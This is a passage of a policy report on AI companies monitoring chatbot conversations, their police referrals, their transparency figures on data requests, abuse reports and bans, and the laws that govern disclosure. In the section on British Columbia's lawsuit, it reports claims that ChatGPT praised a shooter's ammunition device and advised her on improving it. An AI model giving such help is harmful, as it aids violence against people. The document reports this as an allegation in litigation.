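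Measuring what the police found would be more practical. A recently bought weapon, a map of the target or a trip there would suggest that the user had begun to prepare. Finding none of these would not prove that the user was harmless, especially if the police arrived early. But if the police almost never found signs of preparation after a company's referrals, the company would have difficulty defending its threshold for reporting users.

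### Do people hold back when someone may be reading?

A company reports only a tiny share of its users, but the possibility of being reported may change what many others type. The best-known study of this effect is *Chilling Effects* (2016), by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney. It examined how traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, changed after the press revealed mass internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency in June 2013. Penney chose the articles using the Department of Homeland Security's list of keywords for monitoring social media.

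Views of these articles had risen to about 3 million a month just before the revelations. Within two months they fell to about 2.2 million, a drop of more than a quarter, and more than a year later they were still below 2.5 million. Reading an encyclopedia article about al-Qaeda is legal, and most of the people who stopped probably had innocent reasons for reading them.

The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably drew readers to articles on terrorism, so some of the decline may have been fading interest. But Penney also found that the long-term trend turned from rising to falling, which is harder to explain by fading interest.

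Other researchers disagree about how much people changed their behaviour. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, studied Google searches in 11 countries and found that people searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Sören Preibusch, in *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (2015), found that the public had hardly changed its habits. Both findings could be right if most people ignore surveillance but those with sensitive questions do not.

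People tell chatbots things they wouldn't look up in an encyclopedia. An experiment from before ChatGPT suggests this is partly because they think no human is listening. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gale Lucas and colleagues had people answer health questions from an animated interviewer on a screen, and led some to believe that a computer controlled it and others that a person did. Those who believed a computer controlled it reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves and showed their sadness more openly.

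Some users still misunderstand who can read their chats. Jabari Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans for *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns Toward the Use of General-Purpose LLM Chatbots for Mental Health* (2025). They found that participants mistakenly believed the law protected these conversations as it does those with a licensed therapist.

If users speak freely because they don't know about the monitoring, their openness is not consent to it. They may also become less open as news of arrests spreads. The interviews cannot show by how much, since they did not test what people do after learning that a company might report them. A developer could find out by showing a clear notice to a random group of users and comparing how often they and other users raise sensitive subjects, without anyone reading the conversations.

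The same publicity may make reporting less useful. Wilkins points out that people now have an almost endless choice of chatbots. Someone seriously planning an attack can move to one that doesn't monitor conversations, and someone merely ashamed of a violent thought may stop talking about it. Over time, referrals could include fewer dangerous people and more people who don't know their conversations can be reported.

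### What a police visit can cost

A referral may send armed officers to the home of someone in a mental health crisis. *Overlooked in the Undercounted* (Fuller et al., 2015) estimated that at least one in four fatal police encounters in the United States involved a person with severe mental illness. It also estimated that people with untreated severe mental illness were 16 times as likely as other civilians to die in an encounter with the police. The report was published by the Treatment Advocacy Center, an American group that campaigns for psychiatric treatment.

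These estimates are rough because the country had no complete official count of such deaths. They also cover every kind of encounter, not just welfare checks. The chance that any one visit ends in a death is small, but officers responding to a message about a gun will expect danger, and the person who answers the door may not know why they came.

Some users might be helped more by a visit from health workers than from the police. In *A community response approach to mental health and substance abuse crises reduced crime* (2022), Thomas Dee and Jaymes Pyne studied a Denver programme that sent a mental health worker and a paramedic to certain emergency calls instead of the police. They found that reports of the minor offences it targeted fell by 34 percent in the areas it served. Such a team could not safely handle a threatened shooting, but it might suit a user who writes about violence in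 despair and names no target. However, once OpenAI refers a user to the police, the police decide whom to send.

A referral can also do harm without any violence. If the Brazilian farmer is innocent, he lost 54 days of freedom and contact with his son. If the man in San Francisco was joking, he lost an account and now has a police record of an alleged plot to kill. Winning an appeal against a ban would not give the farmer back that time or erase the other man's police record.

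### The case for reporting

People who commit mass public shootings often tell someone first. In *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings in the United States, 1966 to 2019* (2021), Jillian Peterson and colleagues found that nearly half of the attackers they studied had revealed their plans. The US Secret Service examined 67 averted school attack plots in *Averting Targeted School Violence* (2021). Typically, a classmate or someone else noticed what the plotter was saying or writing and reported it.

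If that plotter now confides in a chatbot instead of a classmate, the developer may be the only other party that knows. Supporters of referral can argue that it restores an ordinary safeguard, and that a company also makes a choice when it reads such a message and does nothing. The Brazilian boy and the woman in Katzrin had no say in whether anyone reported the alleged threats against them.

Supporters can also point out that referrals are few, and that a mistaken visit usually ends with an apology while a killing is irreversible. If OpenAI makes 800 referrals a year and one in 100 prevents a death, it saves eight lives a year and makes 99 other referrals for each life saved. Most people would probably accept that. If only one in 10,000 prevents a death, OpenAI saves one life about every 12 years.

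Self-censorship could reverse even the favourable result. Suppose 20,000 people a year keep quiet about violent or suicidal thoughts because they fear a referral, and one in 1,000 of the missing conversations would have led to help that prevented a death. Self-censorship would then lead to 20 deaths a year, compared with the eight lives saved. These figures are invented, but OpenAI has not published real ones to replace them.

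A referral is much easier to justify when the user names a victim and appears to have a weapon, because the police can quickly check both. In Katzrin they found the gun and spoke to the wife. As a company lowers its threshold, more of its referrals will concern people who haven't named a victim or made any preparations. The police then have less to check, and each additional referral probably does less good, while the burden of a visit stays the same.

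### Figures that would decide it

Some of the missing evidence is with the developers and some with the police.

| Figure | What it would help to establish | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged users reviewed for each one reported | How selective the reviewers are | The developer |
| Typical and longest time from message to referral | Whether the police can still prevent anything | The developer |
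| Share of referrals in which the police found a weapon or preparations | How often the danger was real | The police |
| Share that ended without any action | How many harmless people bear the cost | The police |
| Injuries, detentions and hospital admissions after a visit | How serious that cost is | The police and hospitals |
| Later violence by users whom reviewers decided not to report | What the threshold misses | Both, if they compare records |
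| Sensitive questions asked with and without a clear notice | How much people censor themselves | The developer, if it runs the test |

Comparing records with the police would extend the monitoring, because the developer would have to name users it had decided not to report. An independent researcher could instead match the two sets of records and publish only totals. The other figures do not require matching records.

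OpenAI's first safety report will cover July to December 2026, which includes the quarter with over 200 referrals. The company has promised "relevant data" but has not said which data. It already claims that the referrals disrupt violent plots, so it presumably knows the outcome of at least some referrals.

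## What do the published figures show?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish half-yearly figures on government requests for user data and on the child abuse material they report. Anthropic also publishes how many accounts it bans. Most of these numbers have risen steeply since 2024. They cover the end of the process, when data leaves the company or a user loses an account. Neither company publishes how many conversations it flags or reads before that point.

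### How a government request works

OpenAI's (2026) rules for government requests took effect on 1 January 2026. An American agency needs a subpoena, court order or search warrant to obtain account details, such as a name, email address or payment record. It needs a warrant or an equivalent to obtain conversations. Prosecutors can often issue subpoenas without the judge's approval that a warrant requires.

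The request must identify the account, the types of records and the time period, and OpenAI says it provides only the data specified. A warrant for a suspect's March conversations should therefore not produce any from April.

*DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (Brewster, Forbes, 2025) describes a case in which federal agents had struggled for a year to identify the administrator of a child exploitation site on the dark web. After the suspect told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT, the agents obtained a warrant for OpenAI's data. Forbes called it the first known federal warrant of its kind. OpenAI had already handed over content in response to 16 requests in 2024, so the case was probably the first to become public rather than the first to happen, although some of those requests may have come from state or foreign authorities.

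In an emergency, an authority can ask OpenAI for user data without a court document. It must describe the danger and explain why there is no time for legal process and how the data would help. OpenAI may then disclose the data if it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious physical injury and that the data is necessary to prevent the harm.

An authority seeking a court order can also ask OpenAI to preserve data in the meantime. OpenAI keeps the data for 90 days and, on request, for another 90. This can override a user's deletion. Suppose a user deletes a chat that OpenAI would normally erase within 30 days, and a preservation request arrives 20 days after the deletion. With an extension, OpenAI could hold the chat until day 200.

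OpenAI promises to notify users before it discloses their data to a government, unless the law forbids it. It may withhold the notice in exceptional circumstances, such as an emergency where a warning could put someone in danger. If a court order requires secrecy, OpenAI notifies the user once the order expires. The promise applies when a government demands data, so it does not cover users whom OpenAI reports on its own initiative.

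The rules are stricter in Europe, where OpenAI's Irish subsidiary provides the service. Irish authorities need an order authorised by a judge even for account details. Authorities in other countries normally have to go through diplomatic or similar channels, though OpenAI may sometimes accept a foreign order directly.

These rules seem to have changed less than OpenAI's criteria for referrals. The July 2024 version was called a "law enforcement" policy (OpenAI, 2024), and the current title refers to government requests. But the older version already addressed government agencies as well as the police, and its emergency exception also required a danger of death or serious physical injury.

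### Requests to OpenAI

OpenAI received 37 government requests in the first half of 2024 and 794 in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. The table omits January to June 2025.

| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 29 (data disclosed in 18) | 8 (6) | 0 |
| July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
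| July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

When authorities requested users' conversations, OpenAI disclosed at least some data in 77 percent of requests in late 2024 and 83 percent a year later. Over the same period, the rate for account-detail requests fell from 75 to 65 percent. Requests for conversations may succeed more often because a judge has normally reviewed them first.

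In late 2025 OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of ten emergency requests. It does not give reasons for refusals. The police may have failed to show an emergency, named an account that OpenAI could not find, or obtained a warrant instead. The number of emergency requests almost tripled in the next six months, but OpenAI's summary for early 2026 gives only the number of requests received, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether OpenAI still refuses most of them.

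One request can concern several people. The 209 successful requests in late 2025 produced data on 392 accounts, though an account may be counted twice if an authority asked first for its details and then for its conversations.

### Growth compared with users

Until the end of 2025, requests grew at about the same rate as ChatGPT's audience. In August 2025 the service had 700 million weekly users, four times as many as a year earlier (Shibu, 2025, *OpenAI Made More Money in the First Six Months of the Year*). Requests rose slightly more than fourfold between the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025, from 71 to 309. OpenAI received about 41 requests per 100 million weekly users in the earlier period and 44 in the later one. Content requests rose faster, from 13 to 75.

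Requests rose much faster than the number of users in early 2026, with the half-yearly total growing by a factor of 2.6. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in November 2025, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025). It would have needed about two billion by mid-2026 to keep the number of requests per user steady, far more than it had.

Requests for user data may be rising because the police have learned from publicised cases that chat records are useful, or because people are telling ChatGPT more. Neither would mean that OpenAI had widened its monitoring, since an authority can request the data of a user whom no classifier has flagged. Requests are also still rare, at about one in six months for every million weekly users. But as they become more common, how long OpenAI keeps conversations matters more.

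### Requests to Anthropic

Anthropic receives far fewer requests than OpenAI, which received 14 times as many in the second half of 2025. In late 2024, Anthropic received one request, for account details, and provided nothing. It received none in the first half of 2025. In the second half, it received 20 non-content requests and disclosed data in seven. It also received two content requests, disclosing data in both, and no emergency requests.

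Part of the difference may be because Anthropic encourages authorities to approach its business customers directly. If the police ask a bank for an employee's conversations with Claude and the bank provides them, the request does not appear in Anthropic's figures.

The two companies also count differently. Anthropic counts the accounts that authorities asked about, whereas OpenAI counts those whose data it disclosed. Anthropic's report for late 2025 also includes seven preservation requests covering 29 accounts, a category that OpenAI's reports leave out. No data is disclosed in response to a preservation request alone, but a demand for the data often follows.

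### National security orders

Neither company includes American national security orders in these totals. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the government can obtain conversations as well as account details. It can also use a national security letter to obtain limited information about a user's identity. The law lets companies report such orders only in broad ranges.

OpenAI reported 0 to 249 orders for late 2025, affecting 0 to 249 accounts. Anthropic uses a narrower range, 0 to 99 for the whole of 2024, but publishes it a year late. Both ranges include zero, so they do not show that either company received any orders. If OpenAI received the maximum, its true total for late 2025 was 558 requests instead of 309.

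### Why referrals do not appear in the count

OpenAI's tables count requests from authorities, so they leave out reports that OpenAI volunteers. The company's warning to the FBI about the Brazilian farmer would not have added to the totals unless an authority later asked for more data. The figure of over 200 referrals in one quarter came from a separate announcement.

Referrals can still increase the number of requests, because police who receive one may obtain a warrant for the rest of the conversation, and that warrant counts as a content request. Some of the growth in 2026 may therefore have begun with OpenAI's own monitoring. OpenAI could clarify this by publishing the number of requests that followed a referral.

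OpenAI's written rules set a higher standard for emergency requests from police than for its own referrals. An emergency request requires a danger of death or serious physical injury, while OpenAI's April 2026 notice on referrals does not specify how serious the harm must be. Read literally, the rules let OpenAI volunteer a conversation that it would refuse to disclose if police made an emergency request for it. OpenAI's reviewers may be stricter in practice, but the company does not publish enough about the referrals to show whether they are.

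The count also excludes demands from private litigants in civil lawsuits, which OpenAI (2026) handles through a separate process. The order to give The New York Times and other publishers 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, came from such a lawsuit. The content requests that OpenAI met in late 2025 covered 84 accounts. The government figures therefore omit by far the largest known disclosure of conversations outside the company.

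### Reports of child abuse material

OpenAI makes most of its reports to the authorities through the CyberTipline, which companies use to send NCMEC the CSAM reports that US law requires.

| Period | OpenAI's reports | Pieces of content | Pieces per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

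OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased 79-fold in the first year, while the number of users grew about fourfold, according to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. But the number of pieces of content reported rose only 23-fold. In early 2024 a typical report covered several images or other items, and a year later the average was one. OpenAI may have started reporting items separately instead of grouping them, which would raise the number of reports without any additional abuse material.

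OpenAI reported almost six times as much content per user in 2025. People may have misused the service more, or OpenAI may have become better at finding the material, but the totals don't show which. Growth then slowed, and OpenAI made 69 percent more reports in early 2026 than a year earlier.

The reports do not show how many people OpenAI reported, because OpenAI may send several reports about one user or one image. It files supplementary reports when it has more information about the worst cases, such as continuing abuse. If ten people upload the same picture, OpenAI may file ten reports on ten pieces of content.

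Anthropic's figures are smaller but have grown quickly too. It reported 421 pieces of content in late 2024, 613 in early 2025 and 5,005 in late 2025. For the first half of 2026, it instead published the number of reports, 15,079. One report can cover several pieces, as OpenAI's early figures show, so the latest number is not directly comparable with the others.

Anthropic also widened its search. In August 2025 it described using hash matching to find known material, and by January 2026 it was also using classifiers. This change explains little of the increase, because hash matching still produced 84 percent of the reports in early 2026. Another 193 reports concerned grooming, trafficking, immediate danger to a child and similar cases. These reports and those from hash matching and the new classifier add up to 254 fewer than the total, and Anthropic does not explain the gap.

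### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
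| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The totals include bans for reasons other than misuse. In February and August 2025, Anthropic gave breaches of its usage policy as the only reason for bans (Anthropic, 2025). By January 2026, it had added breaches of its consumer terms, commercial terms and rules on supported regions (Anthropic, 2026). A ban on a harmless user in an unsupported country can therefore count the same as a ban on someone who uses Claude to write malware.

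The new wording may describe bans that Anthropic was already making. Its usage policy had prohibited sharing accounts with people in unsupported places since June 2024, so the older totals may include some bans of this kind. The new wording also cannot explain the latest jump, because it was already in place when Anthropic published the figure of 1.45 million.

The number of banned accounts can also exceed the number of people banned, because software can open accounts in bulk and one operator who returns after every ban can add hundreds to the total. Anthropic (2026) does not divide the bans by reason, so the 11.4 million could reflect a campaign against fake accounts, a wider search for misuse, or both. A four-row table of bans, with one row for each policy or set of terms, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

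The share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled in early 2026. If it had stayed at 3.3 percent, Anthropic would have restored about 13,000 accounts instead of 42,000. Its bans may have become less accurate, or its reviewers may have become more willing to correct mistakes. Region rules could also have contributed, since a traveller wrongly taken to live in an unsupported country may be able to prove where they live more easily than a novelist can prove an innocent purpose. Users do not seem to have become more willing to appeal, since about 3.5 percent of the bans led to an appeal, roughly the same as in late 2025.

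### What the companies leave out

No published report gives the number of conversations flagged, the number that staff read, or the number of false alarms for each category of misuse.

| Figure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations flagged | Not published | Not published |
| Conversations read by staff | Not published | Not published |
| False alarms by category | Not published | Not published |
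| Accounts banned | No worldwide total | Published, with all reasons combined |
| Appeals and reversals | No worldwide total | Published |
| Reports of child abuse material | Published | Published, by detection method |
| Referrals over violence | "Over 200" for one quarter | Not published |
| Government requests | Published | Published |

The missing numbers would show wider monitoring soonest. In an invented example, a developer adds a new category of forbidden content. Flags rise from 1 million to 3 million a month, and the number of conversations that staff read rises from 100,000 to 300,000. Most of the new flags are mistaken, so bans rise only from 10,000 to 10,200. If the developer published only its bans, it would report a 2 percent increase in a month when its staff read three times as many conversations.

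The number of conversations read would also show how much monitoring intrudes on innocent users, because the figures for bans and reversals leave out flags that staff dismiss.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires further reports, but they cover only part of the monitoring. Anthropic's covers only the Claude.ai features subject to the Act, and its first edition began in May 2025. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its search function, its developer forum and other services, but only for users in the EU. The EU's standard template includes the accuracy of automated moderation, the closest figure to a false alarm rate, but breaks it down by service and language rather than by type of misuse.

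The European figures are also easy to misread. OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions of service, so the number of suspensions overstates how many people lost access. It may also count several actions against one piece of content. OpenAI reported no orders from EU member states in 2025, but that category covers only orders under two articles of the Digital Services Act, so European police may still have sought data by other legal routes.

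### The Community Safety Report

OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. According to Rijo, it will deal with violence prevention, other "community safety issues" and how well the safeguards work. OpenAI also promises to explain how it trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to problems.

The report could make scope creep easier to notice, because OpenAI says it will include policy changes. A similar report on the second half of 2025, published in early 2026, might have disclosed the looser referral criteria before a minister demanded an explanation. That depends on whether OpenAI counts changes to its reviewers' internal criteria as policy changes. Those criteria are not part of the usage policy, and OpenAI has not said whether the report will cover them.

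OpenAI has committed to sharing "meaningful findings", but Rijo observed that this leaves the company to decide what is meaningful. It has not promised to publish referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans. Bot Mutiny noted that the October announcement also gave no figures for chats ended or accounts paused, and did not define the warning signs that will make ChatGPT more cautious.

The first edition of OpenAI's report will be hard to interpret even if it contains many numbers. OpenAI announced its new safeguards, such as ending chats that fixate on violence, on 30 October, so the report will cover about four months under the old arrangements and at most two under the new ones. Monthly figures would let readers see what changed, which a single total would hide. Unless OpenAI also includes figures for earlier periods, readers will have to wait for the second edition, in the second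 half of 2027, to compare one half-year with another.

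## Does the law narrow the monitoring or widen it?

American and European laws limit what governments can order AI developers to search for and, to some extent, what developers can disclose. They do much less to stop a developer from searching its users' conversations for something new. Pressure to widen the monitoring comes from 41 lawsuits that accuse OpenAI of failing to warn police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter, and from calls to make such warnings compulsory.

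### What American law lets a developer disclose

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids companies that carry or store the public's communications from disclosing the contents, with some exceptions. The exception that best fits a police referral is in the U.S. Code section *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records*. It allows a provider to give contents to a government body if the provider believes in good faith that "an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury" requires disclosure without delay.

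A provider that acts in good faith can be wrong about the danger, but it must believe the danger is serious and urgent. The exception probably would not cover a threatened shove, although OpenAI's April 2026 notice could cover one. If the Act applies to ChatGPT, OpenAI therefore cannot lower this threshold by rewriting its own policy.

Other exceptions might let a company avoid that minimum. A provider may give the police evidence of a crime if it obtained the evidence "inadvertently", although a company that scans for violence would struggle to call its discovery inadvertent. A provider may also disclose the contents of a conversation where necessary to protect its own rights or property, or with the user's consent. A developer could argue that users consented by accepting its privacy policy. If a court agreed, the developer's terms would largely determine what it could disclose.

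The Act also requires the Attorney General to report to Congress each year on emergency disclosures of contents to the Department of Justice. The report must give the number of accounts and summarise the basis for disclosure in cases that closed without charges. This is a partial check on how often such warnings end without charges. The requirement covers tips to the FBI, which is part of the department, but not Anthropic's report to the San Francisco police.

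### Does the Act cover chatbots?

On 3 December 2026 Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT. OpenAI had cited the Act as a reason to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations sealed, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The finding concerns OpenAI's arguments in one dispute about court records, so another judge could still decide that the Act covers chatbots.

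Many lawyers think the Act covers chatbots. According to Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026), it applies to services that let users send or receive communications and to services that store or process data for the public. A chatbot arguably does both, since it transmits prompts and replies and keeps a history. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, adds that for over 20 years courts have treated the data people exchange with websites as electronic communications, even though a computer is at the other end. Federal agents also cited the Act when they sought a warrant for ChatGPT data in 2025, though Pfefferkorn concedes that they may have just copied their usual template.

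Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* summarises the views of a panel of privacy lawyers, who thought the Act probably covered many chatbots but warned that its outdated definitions could lead a court to decide otherwise.

A second argument against coverage depends on what a company does with the data. The Act protects contents held by a storage or processing service if the provider may not access them for purposes other than storage or processing. In a 2024 opinion, a California appeals court held that Snap and Meta fell outside the Act because they accessed customers' content for their own business purposes. The state's supreme court agreed to review the decision. Pell and Salgado (2024) said in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court* that the ruling removed protections that had stopped platforms from disclosing what users wrote.

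That reasoning would probably apply to AI developers, because they read conversations to enforce their policies and some train models on them. If such access takes a company outside the Act, monitoring would weaken the main federal limit on disclosing what the company finds, and using the conversations for more purposes would weaken it further.

### Why companies must report abuse material but need not search for it

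The duty to report CSAM to NCMEC comes from a different federal law, section 2258A of the criminal code, and applies once a provider has actual knowledge of an apparent offence. Under the same section, providers do not have to monitor users or communications, or "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for offences. A developer that never looks will rarely have anything to report, but one that uses hash matching and classifiers, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, must report any apparent offences it finds.

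Congress has widened the reporting duty without adding a duty to search. In 2024 the REPORT Act added child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children to the offences that providers must report. It also requires providers to preserve reported material for a year, up from 90 days. The largest providers can be fined up to $850,000 for a first knowing and wilful failure to report. The added offences are still crimes against children, but reporting them requires companies to interpret conversations as well as recognise illegal files.

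Congress has a practical reason to leave companies' searches voluntary. Under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, the government normally needs a warrant to read someone's private messages, but a company that searches its own service on its own initiative does not. If the government compels the search, the company may count as the government's agent, and defendants could ask courts to exclude what it found.

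The Supreme Court applied this principle to private railway companies in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). Federal rules required the companies to test staff for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents, and permitted other tests. The Court treated both the required and the optional tests as government searches, because the government had encouraged even the optional ones. It still upheld the tests, though they were done without warrants, because they served railway safety. A law that required AI developers to scan for violent plans would therefore face a serious challenge, but the government could defend it as a safety measure.

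### What Ackerman and Wilson decided

Two later cases concern what happens after a company reports. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one of an email's four attached images to a known abuse image. AOL sent the email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened the message and all four attachments. A federal appeals court held that NCMEC was a government entity or agent, and that its analyst had searched more than AOL had. The court did not hold that AOL was a government agent.

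In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's system matched the hashes of four email attachments to those of images its staff had seen before, but nobody at Google opened the attachments. A police investigator then opened them without a warrant. The appeals court held that this violated the Fourth Amendment because the investigator saw more than Google had. Two other appeals courts had reached the opposite result on hash matches, so the rule differs by region.

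*Wilson* protects users from the police, but it also gives companies a reason to have staff read more before they report, so employees may see more users' conversations. The police may need a warrant to open a conversation that only a classifier has examined, but if an employee has already read it, the police can argue that reading the same text reveals nothing further.

These protections also depend on whether users can reasonably expect their chats to be private. Under the third-party doctrine, people may lose constitutional protection for information they voluntarily give to a company, such as bank records. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (May 2026) found no federal ruling on how the doctrine applies to chatbot histories. Best Lawyers, a legal directory, points to a 2010 appeals court decision, *United States v. Warshak*, which protected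 emails held by a provider. A prompt resembles an email because the user writes it and entrusts it to a company. If courts rejected the comparison, the main constitutional obstacle to compulsory scanning would largely disappear.

### Purpose limitation in Europe

European law comes closest to a direct rule against scope creep. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), companies must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process it in ways incompatible with those purposes. If neither consent nor a specific law allows a new use, the company must judge whether that use is compatible by considering how closely the new purpose is linked to the original one, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the consequences for the person and the safeguards in place.

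Suppose a developer stores conversations to detect cyberattacks and later decides to search them for signs of depression. Both uses might come under "safety", but the second involves health data and could lead the company to contact a relative, which somebody asking for help with code would not expect. The developer would have a weak case that the new purpose is compatible with the original one. Its case would be strong if it instead searched the same records for a new kind of cyberattack. The developer must also tell users about a new purpose before it starts using their data for it. If OpenAI's unannounced change to its referral criteria amounted to a new purpose, this requirement would rule out that kind of change.

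The rule is only as strict as the first description of the purpose, which may be broad. European data protection authorities warned in 2013 that a purpose as general as "IT security" would usually be too vague without more detail, but a regulator has to enforce that view against a particular company. The GDPR also leaves room for referrals, since its recitals treat reporting possible crimes or threats to public security in individual cases as a legitimate interest.

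In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million under the GDPR. It objected to the company's legal basis for processing users' data, its unclear privacy notice and its lack of age checks. The decision shows that regulators will examine how a chatbot company explains its use of conversations, but the authority did not rule on how far a developer may extend a search for misuse.

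### The ban on general monitoring duties

The EU's Digital Services Act bars governments from imposing a general obligation on online intermediaries to monitor what they transmit or store, or to actively look for illegal activity. That would rule out an order to check every conversation for planned violence, though an order to remove one identified illegal file can be lawful. The ban applies to governments, so a company can still choose to monitor everyone.

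The EU's Digital Services Act bans governments from requiring general monitoring by services that transmit, cache or host information provided by users. A chatbot doesn't fit neatly into these categories, because it writes half of the conversation. Its stored chat history looks more like hosting, and OpenAI and Anthropic both publish reports under the Act for at least some features. If a chatbot or one of its features falls outside the Act, its users lose the protection of the ban. EU lawmakers could also make an exception in a later law, as the Commission's original plan to order the scanning of private messages showed.

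The same Act imposes a reporting duty that may be broader than OpenAI's policy. Article 18 requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly when it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety, whether the crime has happened, is under way or is likely to happen. OpenAI's policy requires the danger to be imminent, but Article 18 does not. For European users, a developer that counts as a host may therefore have to report a threat that OpenAI's published threshold would exclude. It does not have to search for such threats, but the duty applies more often as its reviewers read more conversations.

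### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

In the United States, the strongest legal pressure to report more comes from lawsuits. Seven suits by victims' families became public in April 2026, the day after OpenAI published its notice on police referrals. Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post* reports that the company published the notice while reporters were asking for comment on the suits. The timing suggests that the litigation influenced the notice, although OpenAI had announced looser criteria two months earlier.

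Teachers, students and a principal sued OpenAI on 2 September, alleging that it knew about the planned attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province then sued too, claiming that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

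The plaintiffs must show that OpenAI owed the victims a duty, because American law does not normally require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on an exception for psychotherapists. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect people whom their patients threaten. Stacey argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including the shooter.

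OpenAI replied on 18 November that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. A therapist also has professional training and meets the patient, whereas OpenAI's reviewers see text from a stranger. California also limits therapists' liability to cases in which a patient communicates "a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim or victims". If the shooter described violence without indicating whom she might attack, even a therapist might not have been liable. The plaintiffs can answer that the risk was foreseeable whatever the reviewers' profession, because trained reviewers saw enough to recommend calling the police.

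OpenAI also argues that conversations with its chatbot deserve the same free speech protection as books and video games. That defence applies more directly to ChatGPT's replies than to the company not reporting the shooter. British Columbia's suit challenges both, alleging unsafe design as well as negligence, according to TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). According to magazine reports summarised by The Canadian Press, ChatGPT praised an ammunition device the shooter had made and advised her on improving it. A developer could address that complaint by changing the model's replies, without reporting more users.

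The parties also disagree about where to hold the trials. In September, OpenAI asked to move them to British Columbia, whose institutions, witnesses and records are central to the case (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The plaintiffs answered that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account worked in California, and that under British Columbia's rules some families might recover little more than funeral costs. The location therefore affects how much a missed warning could cost OpenAI.

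On 3 December, Corley ordered that the shooter's conversations be released on 8 December, except for passages on weapons and explosives. Outsiders may then be able to judge OpenAI's June 2025 decision. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating separately. OpenAI has asked a court to review the commissioner's order for documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

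### Canada's proposals

Canada had no clear legal duty for AI companies to report dangerous users in May 2026, when Giansante called for one in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*. She compared AI companies with banks, which must report transactions linked to money laundering, and with health professionals, who must report some dangerous patients. She did not propose wording for a reporting threshold. A duty like the one on banks would also involve more monitoring than a simple duty to report, because banks have to examine transactions to find the suspicious ones.

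Canada's federal privacy law already lets a company disclose personal data in "an emergency that threatens the life, health or security of an individual", but the company must then promptly inform the person whose data it disclosed in writing. It doesn't have to notify them if it instead volunteers the information to a government institution on reasonable grounds that somebody has broken or is about to break the law. A developer can therefore choose to report a user on those grounds without telling them.

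In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes (2026) warned ministers against starting with compulsory reporting. They argued that it would make companies search and disclose private conversations on a scale that fits poorly with Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, and would take effect only when harm was already close. They proposed adding chatbots to a revised version of the online harms bill that Parliament had failed to pass. Companies would have to assess risks, publish plans to reduce them and disclose their criteria for contacting the police, and an independent regulator could penalise them.

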